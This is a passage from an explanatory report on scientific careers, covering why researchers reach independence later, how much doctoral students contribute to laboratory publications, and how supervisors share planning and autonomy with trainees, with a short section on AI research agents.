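A shortage of faculty posts could also delay independence. If professors retire later and universities create few new posts, young scientists have to wait, however much they know. PIs may also keep skilled trainees because a fifth-year postdoc produces more than a beginner. Funders may cause delay too, by asking for more preliminary results or favoring experienced applicants. These explanations lead to different predictions.

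| Explanation | What should take longer | Where the delay should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of knowledge | Learning enough for a first original result, with narrower expertise at the end | Any field that accumulates knowledge, with or without laboratories |
| Queue for faculty posts | The wait between PhD and faculty post | Fields with many PhDs per post and few good jobs elsewhere |
| PIs keeping skilled trainees | The later years of the PhD and postdoc | Laboratory fields where PIs' grants pay trainees |
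| Funding rules | The time to a first grant, with changes when the rules change | Fields where nobody can start without a large grant |

The burden of knowledge best explains the slow, century-long rise. Jones found that economics laureates also made their contributions at later ages, although they rarely needed large grants or a laboratory full of postdocs. A queue for university posts cannot easily explain why inventors took longer to obtain a first patent, since many inventors work for companies.

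The burden of knowledge explains the jump in biomedicine poorly. At the pace Jones measured among inventors, the median age at first R01 would have risen by about a year and a half between 1990 and 2016, but it rose by seven years. Cancer research may have deepened faster than technology in general, but it kept deepening in the early 2000s, when the age levelled off. The theory could still explain the plateau if researchers began to specialise faster at that point, but that would need evidence.

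A queue for posts fits the timing better. American universities lost the right to impose a retirement age on professors in 1994. Between 1990 and 2016, the number of R01 applicants aged 65 to 69 at the National Cancer Institute grew eightfold, while the number aged 35 to 39 stayed flat. Antman and colleagues found no significant difference in funding rates between age groups in any of the four years they compared. But relatively few young scientists applied, as one would expect if they were waiting for a post that let them do so.

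The contrast with computing supports the same conclusion. Many computing PhDs skip the postdoc and go into industry, where some start doing research at once. Plentiful jobs outside universities explain this difference more naturally than the growing depth of biology does. Computer science has also advanced, so if deeper fields required several more years of training, we would expect computer scientists to need them too.

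The effect of PIs' interest in keeping trainees is harder to judge. Cancer researchers did not become noticeably older at PhD, as they should have if PIs had increasingly delayed graduation. PIs may still have kept people longer as postdocs. But a PI who offers a fourth or fifth year may be taking advantage of an existing queue for faculty posts, and data on ages cannot distinguish between these explanations. Postdocs have also become much more common since 1994 in the social sciences, where PIs' research grants support relatively few students. Demand for laboratory labour is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, but a shortage of faculty posts could have the same effect in both laboratory fields and the social sciences.

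Funding rules seem to have influenced who wins grants but had little effect on the typical age of winners. In 2009 NIH began giving special consideration to applicants for a first major grant who were within ten years of their PhD or clinical training. According to NIH (2026), 29.8% of these early-stage applicants won an R01 or comparable grant in 2023, compared with 18.0% of other first-time applicants. Selection may explain some of that gap, because strong applicants tend to succeed early. Among new PIs with PhDs at the National Cancer Institute, the share who had won their first R01 within ten years of the degree fell from 65% in 1996–2002 to 46% in 2010–2016. If the old rules had caused most of the delay, the 2009 change should have reversed it.

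NIH also has a few grants aimed at younger scientists. In 2025, the median age of first-time recipients of one of these, the DP5, was 34, compared with 43 for the ordinary R01. Some people can evidently persuade reviewers that they are ready to run a project long before 43. But only 12 people received a first DP5 that year, compared with 1,230 who received a first R01, and reviewers presumably chose exceptional candidates.

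### Does AI lighten the burden or raise it?

Gusev and Bernal Neira, two researchers at Purdue University, expect AI to make doctoral training longer overall, even if it saves students some time by explaining papers, finding relevant results and filling gaps in their knowledge. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), they describe giving groups of coding agents a topic or a field, access to literature and computing tools, and no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents produced research notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, and estimated that reviewing everything would take them months.

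They argue that agents now do much of the incremental work that junior researchers used to learn from. A newcomer has to know more to contribute something an agent could not, and agents keep improving while she studies. She must also choose directions and judge results across several subfields from the start, which used to be the job of an experienced PI. In Jones's equation, both *D* and *b* go up, and each increase raises *E*. AI also raises the entry level in Garicano and Rayo's apprenticeship model.

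Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment tested agents, not students, so their prediction about newcomers is an inference. They also cite contrary evidence. Human Go players made better and more original moves after superhuman programs appeared, and in early experiments on short writing and consulting tasks, AI assistants helped the weakest performers most. Gusev and Bernal Neira reply that people in those experiments still had to produce the output, whereas someone who directs agents contributes only her knowledge. They are less confident about AI as a teacher. In one education experiment they cite, students who practised with an AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers later did no better on their own than students who had worked without AI.

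Both sides could be right about the mechanism they describe, and the length of training depends on which mechanism is stronger. Suppose a student needs six years to learn enough to contribute to research, and AI raises the requirement to what would once have taken nine. If AI also helps her learn 50% faster, she still needs six years. If she learns only 20% faster, she needs seven and a half. The Go result suggests that people can learn from a machine that surpasses them, but Go players don't have to beat the machine to have a career.

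Team size could give an early but ambiguous indication of change. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a finding that the long decline in solo authorship has stopped, and partly reversed, since late 2022. Specialists may now be getting from AI the knowledge they used to get from co-authors, or experienced researchers may have stopped taking on juniors. The ages of the solo authors would help to distinguish these explanations, because more of them should be young if AI is lightening the burden.

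The answer may also differ between fields. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory considers a world where AI outperforms people at nearly all scientific work that a computer can handle, and expects experiments and measurements to become the scarce resource. The level a newcomer has to reach could rise very fast in pure mathematics, where AI agents can find and check proofs. A cell biologist can still contribute by making a measurement that nobody has made.

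But making measurements may not teach her to decide which ones are worth making. DeBardeleben points out that junior scientists acquire judgment through delegated work, including failed runs and imperfect data, and that laboratories will need a deliberate substitute if agents take over the routine work. One option, which DeBardeleben borrows from aviation and nuclear control, is to keep some steps of an automated process manual so that people stay in practice. A PhD student would then spend weeks on an analysis that an agent could finish in an afternoon. Her training would take as long as before, but the laboratory would no longer need her results.

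## Publication counts and lab rosters as measures of trainees' output

A laboratory needs its students' results to the extent that its output would shrink without them. The simplest evidence is the number of papers that carry students' names. Staff lists add the people who worked in a laboratory without appearing on its papers, and allow a comparison between laboratories with more and fewer trainees. Natural experiments in which the number of students changed are more convincing still. The estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

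### Students' names on papers

Journals print authors' names but rarely their positions, so counting students' papers requires a list of students. For *On the shoulders of students?*, Larivière (2011) obtained a list from the Quebec education ministry of all 27,393 people who were doctoral students in the province between 2000 and 2007. Larivière searched for their names in the Web of Science, a database of journal articles. The database gave only initials for first names, so the first search produced 313,367 matches. Larivière rejected nine-tenths of them, using an algorithm and a good deal of reading. A paper counted as a student paper if at least one author was a doctoral student in the year it appeared or the year before.

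Students contributed to about a third of the province's papers. Both this share and a student's chance of publishing at all varied between fields.

| Field | University papers with a student author | Students who published during the PhD |
|---|---|---|
| Health | About 30% | 63% |
| Natural sciences and engineering | About 30% | 40% |
| Social sciences | 19% | 10% |
| Arts and humanities | 13% | 4% |

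The Web of Science covers books and French-language journals poorly, which lowers the figures in the last two rows. Because it misses professors' books too, Larivière compared students with professors. Health students were almost as likely as health professors to have published a paper, whereas humanities students were 7.4 times less likely than their professors. This is partly because a humanities thesis is closer to a book than to a set of articles. Fields also differ in whom they credit as authors. A biologist who runs some of the experiments usually becomes a co-author, but a history student who spends a summer in the archives for a professor's book may only be thanked in the acknowledgements.

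Larivière also compared citations, after adjusting for discipline and year. Papers with student authors received fewer citations than other Quebec papers in health, the social sciences and the humanities, but more in the natural sciences and engineering. Larivière suggests that experimental work draws on technical skill and curiosity, which students have, while theory takes maturity. Large physics collaborations may also explain the higher citation counts. In the natural sciences and engineering, student papers had an average of 34 authors and other papers 23, and papers from big collaborations tend to attract more citations regardless of who wrote them.

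In *UK Doctoral Graduates' Contribution to Innovation*, Chen, Lawson and colleagues (2026) started from the British Library's catalogue of theses and searched for papers by 347,838 people who completed a PhD between 2000 and 2020. They counted papers published from three years before the thesis to one year after it. In science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine (STEMM), the average rose from 1.6 papers per graduate in 2000 to more than 3.5 in recent years. The median was lower, at one paper in most of these fields and two in the physical sciences, where a quarter of graduates had more than four.

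Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to greater pressure on students to publish, but also to new journals and to databases that index more of them. Some of the increase may therefore be papers that would not have been counted in 2000.

The British data are also relevant to a laboratory's other product, trained researchers. Larivière found that Quebec students who published more were more likely to finish the doctorate and published more afterwards, but the data could not show which caused which, since able students may do all three. In Britain, the share of graduates who published during the PhD rose from 37% to 56% over twenty years. The share who published from two years after the PhD onwards stayed between 45% and 50%, except among recent graduates, who have not had time to publish. If publishing as a student made people stay in research, the later share should have risen too, unless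 a shortage of research jobs held it down.

Graduates who continue to publish write more than their predecessors did. STEMM graduates of 2000 averaged about 3.5 papers in the five-year period that began two years after the thesis, while those of the early 2010s averaged more than 5.5 (both averages include people who published nothing). Graduates who stop publishing may still do research. Only 43% of engineers published after the PhD, compared with 56% of medical graduates, but many engineers work for companies that prefer to keep their results private. Patent citations capture some of what publication counts miss. Of the STEMM graduates who published during the PhD, 32% wrote something in those years that a patent later cited.

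### What an author list leaves out

Larivière uses "full counting", which credits every author with the whole paper, so the shares of students, postdocs and professors can easily add up to more than 100%. "Fractional counting" divides the credit among the authors, usually equally. Suppose a province produces 100 papers with five authors each, and 33 of them have one student author. Full counting gives students a 33% share, while fractional counting with equal division gives them 6.6%, because they hold 33 of the 500 author places.

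The share of papers that the province would lose without its students depends on what the students did, and neither 33% nor 6.6% measures it. If each student drew one figure for an almost finished paper, the province might lose none. If each student made measurements that nobody else had time to make, it would lose all 33 papers. If students also maintained the microscope on which another 20 papers depended, it could lose 53.

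The relevant measure for deciding whether to add or remove a student is her marginal contribution, the difference her presence makes to total output. Marginal contributions do not divide up the credit for a paper. If a paper needs both the student's measurements and the PI's idea, each person's marginal contribution is one whole paper, because removing either person would leave no paper.

Longer author lists also raise the share of papers with a student author, even if students do the same fraction of the research. If one author in twenty is a student and students are distributed at random, 23% of papers with five authors will include a student, as will 64% of papers with twenty. Larivière found that student papers had an average of 18.9 authors and other papers 9.8, and interpreted this as a sign that students get help from experienced colleagues. That may be so, but a long list is also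 more likely to include a student by chance.

The number of papers per graduate has the same problem. Conti and Liu (2015), in *The (Changing) Knowledge Production Function*, followed trainees in MIT's biology department from 1970 to 2000. Later trainees had more co-authors, mostly from outside their laboratory. They also wrote fewer first-author papers and took longer to publish the first one.

If British science changed in a similar way, a graduate with 3.5 papers may not have done twice as much research as an earlier graduate with 1.6. In a hypothetical case where each earlier paper had four authors and each later paper had eight, splitting credit equally among authors would give the earlier graduate a fractional count of 0.40 and the later one 0.44.

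Team size may also explain part of a gap between men and women in the British data. In STEMM fields, 64% of men and 62% of women published during the PhD, but men averaged 3.3 papers and women 2.4. Fields with more men may also have longer author lists. If so, an average across all of STEMM would combine the effect of longer lists with differences in the work men and women did.

### Everyone on the staff list

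Staff lists include technicians who never became authors and students whose projects failed. *Bringing the lab back in* (Conti and Liu, 2015) uses complete lists for the same MIT department from 1966 to 2000. The data cover 119 PIs and 5,694 laboratory members, including 1,395 graduate students, 1,798 postdocs with fellowships and 1,328 postdocs without. Counting each laboratory once per year gives 1,482 laboratory-years, averaging nearly 14 members each. The number of postdocs grew over the period, while the numbers of students and technicians hardly changed.

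Conti and Liu estimated how a laboratory's output varied with the number of each type of member. They measured output first by papers per year, then by the chance of publishing in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, which they treated as a sign of a breakthrough.

| Laboratory members | More of them, more papers? | More of them, more papers in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*? |
|---|---|---|
| Postdocs with fellowships | Yes, the strongest relationship | Yes |
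| Postdocs without fellowships | Yes | No detectable relationship |
| Graduate students | Only slightly | Yes, about as much as postdocs with fellowships |
| Technicians | No detectable relationship | Yes |

On these results, a PI who wanted as many papers as possible would hire postdocs, while one who wanted a paper in *Cell* would also want students and a good technician. Weighting papers by journal standing did not change the results for total output, so the difference seems specific to the very top journals and not a matter of quality in general.

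The contrast may arise because students, who have more time, and fellows, who have more freedom, took on riskier projects than postdocs on a PI's grant. But the staff lists do not show who worked on what, and there are other explanations. Students who can choose between laboratories may go where the exciting results already are. Fellowship committees pick postdocs who look promising, and a fellow who brings her own salary leaves the PI with more money for other expenses.

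The null results also need caution, because postdocs without fellowships may have contributed to breakthroughs in a way too small or too irregular to detect in 1,482 laboratory-years. MIT's biology department is also not typical. Its students had got through one of the most selective admissions processes in the country, and students might add less in a department with weaker applicants.

Conti and Liu argue that estimating a laboratory's size from the names on its papers may give a badly wrong number, as the result for technicians suggests. If only five of a laboratory's ten members appeared as authors, its output per person would look twice as high as it was.

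### When the number of students changes

Good departments attract both students and research money, so they would publish more than others even if students contributed nothing. To isolate the students' effect, economists look for an "instrument", something that changes the number of students but has no other effect on the number of papers.

*Skilled Immigration and Innovation* (Stuen, Mobarak and Maskus, 2012) estimates how doctoral students affect a department's publications, using changes in the students' home countries as instruments for enrolment. China, for example, lifted all its restrictions on study in the United States in 1984 and restored some in 1989. A chemistry department that had long taken many Chinese students would gain more of them in 1984 than one that had taken few. If its publications then also increased more, the extra students are a likely reason. The study also uses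 changes in income abroad and, for American students, in unemployment at home. It adjusts for each department's research spending, for permanent differences between departments, and for trends in each field and university. According to the researchers' summary for VoxEU, an economics website, the data cover 23 fields of science and engineering at 100 American universities from 1973 to 1998, with over three million articles.

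One more international student raised a department's output by 0.97 papers for each year she was enrolled. One more domestic student raised it by 0.84, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The average department had 46.8 students and published 44.1 papers a year, so output grew almost in proportion to enrollment, with one more student meaning 2.1% more students and about 2% more papers.

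Multiplying 0.84 or 0.97 by all 46.8 students gives 89% or 103% of the department's papers. Students could not plausibly deserve that much of the credit, but their marginal contributions could be that large, since many of the same papers would also have disappeared without a professor. The estimates come from fairly small changes in enrolment, so they don't show that a department with no students would publish nothing. A department that lost all its students would hire other people or do other work.

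The effect on publications also depends on which students a department gains or loses. When enrolment from abroad changed because families could better or worse afford it, the effect per student was only about half as large as when it changed for other reasons. Stuen and colleagues explain that rising incomes allow weaker applicants to come because they can now pay. A visa rule that keeps out people without savings would therefore reduce the number of papers by more per excluded student than one that mostly keeps out weaker applicants.

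The estimates look high next to the authorship counts. British STEMM graduates of 2000 averaged 1.6 papers over five years, or 0.32 a year, about a third of the American figure. Differences between countries and decades might explain some of the gap, and students may also have helped with papers that did not carry their names. Or the estimates may be too high because the instruments brought in other people too. When China let students leave, visiting scientists and postdocs may have come to the same departments, in which case the estimates would count some of their papers as the students' work.

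### Chinese students and their advisors

Borjas, Doran and Shen (2017) studied individual advisors in mathematics in *Ethnic Complementarities after the Opening of China*. Chinese students had almost disappeared from American universities by the 1970s. They returned after the reforms of December 1978, and the number of American mathematics doctorates awarded to students with Chinese surnames rose from 65 in 1980 to 381 in 1990. These students were much more likely than others to choose an advisor of Chinese heritage, so Borjas and colleagues compared 219 such advisors, identified by surname, with 5,277 others. All the advisors had published before 1986, so none had entered the profession through the new wave of students. Borjas and colleagues treat 1989 as the first year of the full effect, to allow time for applications, a six-year doctorate and publication delays.

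| Advisors | PhD students a year, before 1989 | From 1989 | Papers a year, before 1989 | From 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese heritage | 0.17 | 0.26 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Others | 0.18 | 0.23 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Advisors of Chinese heritage published 0.2 more papers a year, while other advisors published 0.1 fewer, a relative gain of 0.3. This "difference in differences" removes the effect of anything that changed all mathematicians' output equally, such as a new journal.

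The number of students can explain little of the gain. After adjusting for experience, advisors of Chinese heritage gained 0.075 Chinese students a year relative to other advisors and lost 0.047 students of other backgrounds, a net increase of one student every 36 years. Better communication between advisors and students, or better students, must have mattered more than having more students. The advisors also published more sole-authored papers, so students seem to have helped with work for which they would get no credit in a count of authorships.

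The new students did much less for mathematics as a whole. American programmes had a fairly fixed number of places, and the Chinese students took some that would have gone to others. In the departments that received most of them, advisors without Chinese heritage supervised fewer students and published fewer papers than similar advisors elsewhere. In an earlier version, Borjas, Doran and Shen (2015) found that these losses almost exactly cancelled the gains. Each person's loss could be small because more people shared the losses. If each of the 219 advisors gained 0.3 papers a year, a loss of 0.08 for each of about 800 colleagues would cancel the total gain.

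This does not contradict Stuen and colleagues, who measured what happens when a department has more students in total. If the number of places is fixed, an extra student for one advisor means one fewer for another. A funder that pays for a student who would have come anyway, or who displaces another, should likewise expect little change in the number of papers.

Mathematics is also an odd field in which to measure the value of trainees' labour, because a mathematician can work alone. Borjas and colleagues remark that in chemistry, students do most of the research in their advisors' laboratories. Losing a student would therefore probably reduce a chemist's output of papers more than a mathematician's.

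### More hands at elite universities

Professors at famous universities publish more than others. Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022), in *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, attribute most of the difference to the number of people who work for these professors rather than to the professors' own ability. The study covers 78,802 tenured and tenure-track professors at 262 American universities. More prestigious departments have more funded students and postdocs per professor, so their research groups are larger and publish more papers.

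Some of the evidence comes from professors who changed universities. *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) describes a study in which Zhang and colleagues used 778 mid-career researchers in matched pairs. One member of each pair moved to a university with more available labour and the other to one with less. This is better than comparing unmatched professors at Harvard and a smaller university, but the moves were not random. A department may hire someone because it expects her best work to come next, and she may have negotiated for better equipment as well as more students.

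Zhang and colleagues separated papers that professors wrote with members of their group from those they wrote without them. If talent or equipment explained the advantage of elite universities, both kinds should increase with prestige. Only the group papers increased much, and mainly in fields where people normally work in groups. Group members did not publish much more at prestigious universities. Professors at elite universities seem to have more students, but each student does not seem to write many more papers.

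Professors with large groups may have no time left for other papers, so better surroundings might help them without raising the number of papers they write outside the group. Also, not all differences in output come from where people work. *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) found that professors with foreign training published 0.89 more papers a year than others of the same rank and field at the same university.

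Physics World reports that Zhang worries about a feedback loop in which large groups write many papers, win larger grants and hire more people. This loop raises concerns about fairness and is also a reason to distrust simple comparisons between large and small laboratories, including those at MIT. If publishing more papers helps a laboratory bring in students, these comparisons overstate how much students add to its output.

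### How quickly a cut would show

All these estimates come from periods or places where the number of trainees mostly grew, but universities may now have fewer. Chen and colleagues note that UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research, and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, have announced cuts to their PhD support. Chen and colleagues expect that fewer people may start doctorates and, later, fewer will graduate.

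If a department admitted fewer doctoral students in one year, its paper count would probably fall slowly, because the missing students would be beginners who would have published little for some time. In mathematics, Borjas and colleagues allowed a decade between China's reforms and the full effect on advisors' papers. The delay should be shorter in laboratory fields, where students may publish before they graduate, but a count taken a year after a cut might still show no loss.

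If a visa decision suddenly forces out a fourth-year student, the laboratory loses someone who knows its methods and has results partly ready to publish. A PI would hardly regard a new student as a replacement, but the estimates of Stuen and colleagues treat the effect of losing one student as equal in size to that of adding one.

### From names to lost papers

To make the measures easier to compare, the table below applies them to the same hypothetical case, a science department that loses a tenth of its doctoral students and does not replace them. The first two rows use the invented province with 100 papers, and the last two apply the estimates of Stuen and colleagues to the average department in their study.

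| Basis of the estimate | Share of papers lost |
|---|---|
| Students' share of author places | 0.7% |
| Share of papers with a student author | 3.3% |
| Effect of one domestic student | 8.9% |
| Effect of one international student | 10.3% |

The lowest figure is right only if each author did a fifth of the work and the other four could find time for the rest. That is implausible in a field where the student is often the first author and did most of the experiments. The next figure assumes that without the student, every paper with the student's name would be lost and no other paper would be affected. It could be too high for students who made minor contributions and too low for those who also helped with other people's projects.

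If a small cut removes 10% of the students in a laboratory field, a reasonable estimate is that the number of papers falls by 3% to 10%. In the average department studied by Stuen and colleagues, that is a loss of 0.3 to one paper a year for each student who leaves. The lower half of the range seems somewhat more likely, because the upper half would require students to contribute a great deal to papers that do not carry their names. Borjas and colleagues found some sign of this in mathematics, but Zhang and colleagues found that professors with more labour around them did not write many more papers outside their groups.

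The range assumes that nobody replaces the students. If another student does, or if the PI spends the stipend on a technician, the loss will be smaller and could be close to zero. Nobody has measured students' effect in conditions close to those of a department that has lost most of them.

Postdocs would need a separate range. At MIT, an additional postdoc was associated with a larger increase in papers than an additional student was, so laboratories must depend more on their trainees as a whole than these figures for students indicate. But Conti and Liu had no outside event that changed the number of postdocs, so some of the difference may have arisen because productive laboratories attract postdocs.

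## Laboratory surveys of how supervisors divide work and choose projects

A laboratory that needs its students' papers has a reason to give them work that reliably produces papers, even if other work would teach them more. Author lists and staff lists do not show who chose a project or how much of the thinking the student did, so researchers have to ask the people involved. Much of the evidence comes from surveys of Japanese life scientists by Sotaro Shibayama and co-authors. Most Japanese students stay in one laboratory for five years, two for a master's degree and three for a PhD. In the earlier example of a safe and a risky project, that was long enough for even a selfish PI to gain from training a student.

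Shibayama, Baba and Walsh (2013) point out in *Adaptating Organization in Science* that lab heads usually keep a portfolio of projects. Some are challenging and could have great impact, while others are less novel but likely to succeed, so the laboratory always has something to publish. A lab head with ten projects that each have an even chance of success can count on several papers, but a student with only one or two such projects may end up with none.

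A PI can teach a student to find and frame problems by giving her autonomy, which means letting her choose the question, form the hypothesis and design the test. The PI can also encourage exploration, or work that departs from the field's conventions in topic or method. Autonomy and exploration do not always go together, since a student may choose her own question from the laboratory's usual ones, or carry out the PI's detailed plan for something nobody has tried.

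### Who plans, who experiments and who writes

In 2010, Shibayama and colleagues surveyed 900 full professors of biology who had recently held national grants, and 396 replied. For each of six tasks, from choosing the subject to writing the paper, the professors reported whether they, their junior researchers (postdocs and junior faculty) and their PhD students each had a leading role, a supporting role or none. The main analysis covers the 309 laboratories with at least one junior researcher and one PhD student.

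Professors did most of the planning and other laboratory members did most of the experiments, but the division was looser than earlier accounts suggested. These other members took a leading role in planning in about a third of laboratories and in writing in about half. Professors took a leading role in experiments in about half, and some interviewees said that lab heads do bench work simply because they enjoy it.

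Laboratories whose members did more of the planning had more citations per staff member. In the regressions, a one-step increase in members' planning role, such as from supporting to leading, was associated with about 52% more citations in purely basic research laboratories and 43% more in other laboratories. Professors' own bench work was associated with 59% more citations in basic laboratories but 32% fewer in the others. Shibayama and colleagues suggest that plans change often in basic research, so it helps to have the professor nearby when an experiment gives an unexpected result.

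Sharing the planning will not necessarily earn a professor more citations. The citations are to papers from 2007 to 2011, most of which probably appeared before the professors answered the survey, so success may have come first and made it easier to hand over the planning. The count of staff also leaves out PhD students, which makes laboratories with many of them look better than they should.

The results for PhD students are less favourable. Junior researchers led the planning without the students in about 20% of laboratories and together with them in another 20%. Laboratories where junior researchers led had more citations than those where neither group did. This advantage was smaller in basic research when students also led, but larger in applied research. One professor described a PhD student who kept pursuing an unpromising idea until other people's papers proved it wrong. The student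 may have learned a good deal, but the work used a lot of the laboratory's resources.

### What autonomy costs the supervisor

*Sustainable development of science and scientists* (Shibayama, 2019) examines this trade-off among 162 supervising professors and their 791 PhD students in Japanese life science laboratories. Students with more autonomy performed worse in the short term but better in the long term. The supervisor bears the short-term loss, because a student's early papers are also the laboratory's papers. The student has usually left by the time her performance improves, and her later papers do little for her old laboratory. Supervisors therefore have an incentive to withhold autonomy even from students who would benefit from it.

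Differences in ability cannot easily explain both halves of this result. If supervisors gave more freedom to abler students, those students should have done better from the start, and if they mostly left weak students to themselves, those students should have continued to do badly. A student's taste for ambitious questions could explain both, because a student who insists on her own project may publish late but do well in the end under any supervisor.

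Shibayama finds that supervisors can make up for the loss in the long run through the labour or improved reputation they gain from previous students. But this typically happens where students had little scope to explore, which makes their work less original.

Suppose, for illustration, that giving a student autonomy means the laboratory publishes one fewer paper during her PhD. If she stays close to the laboratory's usual topics, autonomy adds three papers to her later career, and the supervisor's benefit equals 40% of them, or 1.2 papers. If she explores, autonomy adds five papers, but the supervisor's benefit equals only 10% of them, or half a paper. A supervisor who considers only the laboratory will grant autonomy only to the student who stays close, although science gains more from the one who explores. Shibayama concludes that such incentives reduce the diversity of research.

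Shibayama's finding suggests that students who stay in their PI's specialty may be more of an asset than a rival, although one might expect PIs to hold back from students who could become competitors.

### From independent student to independent scientist

A later survey shows how autonomy and exploration can be measured and suggests how large their effects might be. In *Early career training and development of academic independence*, Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama (2021) asked 188 Japanese life scientists about their training. All had earned PhDs between 1995 and 2011 and were supervising students by 2018. They rated their past responsibility for five tasks as none, minor or major. Most had major responsibility for planning and performing experiments as PhD students. The table gives the shares for the other three tasks.

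| Task | Major responsibility as a PhD student | Major responsibility as a postdoc |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the subject | 46% | 58% |
| Forming the hypothesis | 68% | 76% |
| Writing the paper | 71% | 76% |

Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama measured exploration by asking respondents whether their research as students was traditional or up to date, widely recognised or not yet recognised, mainstream or niche, orthodox or heterodox in method, and confined to one discipline or spread over several. Most had done fairly conventional work. For example, 73% had stayed within one discipline.

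Respondents who had had major responsibility for the three tasks in the table were 37% more likely to have become associate professors, and 8.2% more likely to have become full professors, than those who had had none. (These are marginal effects, so the figures are probably percentage points.) Autonomy did not clearly predict how original their recent work was, but exploration did. Those who had worked on unconventional topics as students were 67% more likely to have published at least one paper in the previous five years that scored as original on an index of new combinations of knowledge. Exploration did not clearly predict rank. Letting students run their own conventional projects may therefore help them become professors without making their later work more original.

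Everyone in the sample had stayed in academia. Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama started from 1,697 graduates, but only 587 of the Japanese graduates held academic posts in 2017. Of these, 270 replied, and 188 had a faculty position and had supervised a student. If autonomy causes some students to fail and leave research, the sample omits those students and makes autonomy look better than it is.

Respondents may also misremember their training. They reported more autonomy for themselves as trainees than for their own students, which Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama attribute to cognitive bias. Full professors may be especially inclined to remember their early ideas as their own, which would link reported autonomy to rank even if autonomy had no effect. Supervisors may also have given abler students more freedom. The result for autonomy held after adjusting for papers published before the PhD,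 but papers from a two-year master's course are only a rough guide to ability.

Supervisors also tended to train students the way they had been trained. Those who had major responsibility for choosing their subject as PhD students were 27% more likely to give their own students the same responsibility than those who had none. The figure was 26% for forming hypotheses and 56% for performing experiments, but there was no clear link for planning experiments or writing. Supervisors who had done interdisciplinary work as postdocs were 40% more likely to run an interdisciplinary laboratory. Differences between fields explained at most 6% of the variation in autonomy, so a student's freedom depends much more on her supervisor than on her branch of the life sciences.

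If autonomy does pass from supervisor to student, a programme that gives it to today's students will also benefit some of their future students. But the effect fades quickly. If it is truly 27 percentage points in each generation, the next generation of students gains 27 points and the one after that only about 7. Even 27 may be too high, because the same person described both her own training and her students', and someone inclined to see independence would report more of it in both.

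In a study published in *Studies in Higher Education*, Sotaro Shibayama's group at the University of Tokyo surveyed 270 mid-career life scientists and traced their output for 15 years after the PhD. The novelty of their work rose with the time they had spent on their first topic, up to a point, and then fell. Students who change topic too soon may not have learned enough about the first one to see what is missing from it, and those who stay too long may stop looking elsewhere.

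### Freedom with and without guidance

The Japanese results would be less useful abroad if Japanese supervisors were unusually controlling. Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama cite an international survey in which Japan was close to the average for choice of topic and somewhat above it for guidance.

| Country | Chose their own PhD topic | Received intensive faculty guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 60% | 60% |
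| United Kingdom | 64% | 23% |
| United States | 85% | 70% |
| Average of 22 countries | 65% | 47% |

The American figures are the highest in both columns, so a PI can evidently guide students and still let them choose. A Danish survey of 1,243 doctoral students supports this. *Can hands-on supervision get out of hand* separates directive supervision into advising and controlling, and concludes that the benefit of advising could outweigh the harm of controlling. It recommends that supervisors worry less about being too hands-on and more about being too hands-off. However, the students all came from one university, and those who already felt independent may have been more likely to describe their supervisor's interventions as advice.

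### Learning from postdocs and older students

Even a PI who gives good advice may be unavailable. In a 2025 survey by Nature Portfolio, 48% of American PhD students reported spending less than an hour a week with their supervisor. Other people in the laboratory may do much of the everyday teaching.

In *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development*, Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019) measured students' skills directly instead of asking them how much they had learned. They recruited 336 students who began biology PhDs at 53 American universities in 2014. Each year for four years, the students submitted research writing that nobody else had edited. Two raters scored it blind on twelve skills, such as forming a testable hypothesis, using proper controls and recognising a study's limitations. In the second year, the students also reported who took part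 in various activities in their laboratory.

About 35% of the students improved steadily over the four years. The odds of doing so were 4.2 times as high in laboratories where postdocs took part in discussions of the field's current ideas. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 20% of students improved steadily without such postdocs, 51% would do so with them. Having postdocs in the laboratory made no detectable difference by itself. Discussions with senior students predicted improvement between the third and fourth years, but not steady improvement over all four.

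The PI's activities and mentoring did not significantly predict improvement in students' written arguments. But if nearly every PI joins laboratory discussions, there are hardly any laboratories where the PI doesn't take part to use for comparison, and even a large effect would be impossible to detect. PIs may also influence students indirectly, because they choose the postdocs and decide how often the group meets. Since the outcome was skill in written argument, the study cannot show who teaches students to handle cells or choose a promising problem.

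The estimates for postdocs are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 11.1 for the odds ratio of 4.2. Feldon and colleagues tested 78 predictors, though they corrected for the risk of chance findings. By the fourth year, 57% of the writing scores were missing. Laboratories where postdocs discuss ideas with students may differ in other ways, such as having a friendlier PI or more money. The study gives good reason to include postdocs and students in the same discussions, but little reason to replace a PI's supervision with a postdoc's.

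Interviews with 82 of the students make the effect more plausible. Nearly half described postdocs as valued mentors or instructors. They mentioned hands-on teaching and feedback most often, and some said a postdoc had shown them what an academic career might look like or had supported them personally.

The national survey by Shibayama and Kobayashi seems at first to contradict these findings. About 21% of the Japanese graduates had received some instruction from non-faculty, typically postdocs or older students. Among graduates in science, engineering and agriculture, weekly instruction of this kind was associated with about 40% lower odds of an academic career than no such instruction. Students who had it were more satisfied but did not publish more. Weekly instruction from the official supervisor was associated with about 70% higher odds of getting the degree on time, across all fields.

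How Shibayama and Kobayashi asked about supervision may explain the contradiction. They asked each graduate about only the two people who had instructed her most often, so naming a postdoc left one fewer place for a professor. They were therefore partly comparing teaching by a postdoc with teaching by a professor, while Feldon and colleagues compared laboratories where postdocs did and did not take part in discussions, usually under a PI as well. Shibayama and Kobayashi also suggest that students with many non-faculty teachers were in large laboratories, where competition may have put them off academia.

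At less research-intensive universities, graduates who had received more frequent instruction from their official supervisors published slightly less. Shibayama and Kobayashi think this was probably because weaker students needed more help. If so, simply comparing graduates by how often they were supervised would make good supervision look harmful.

### Grants, deadlines and safe projects

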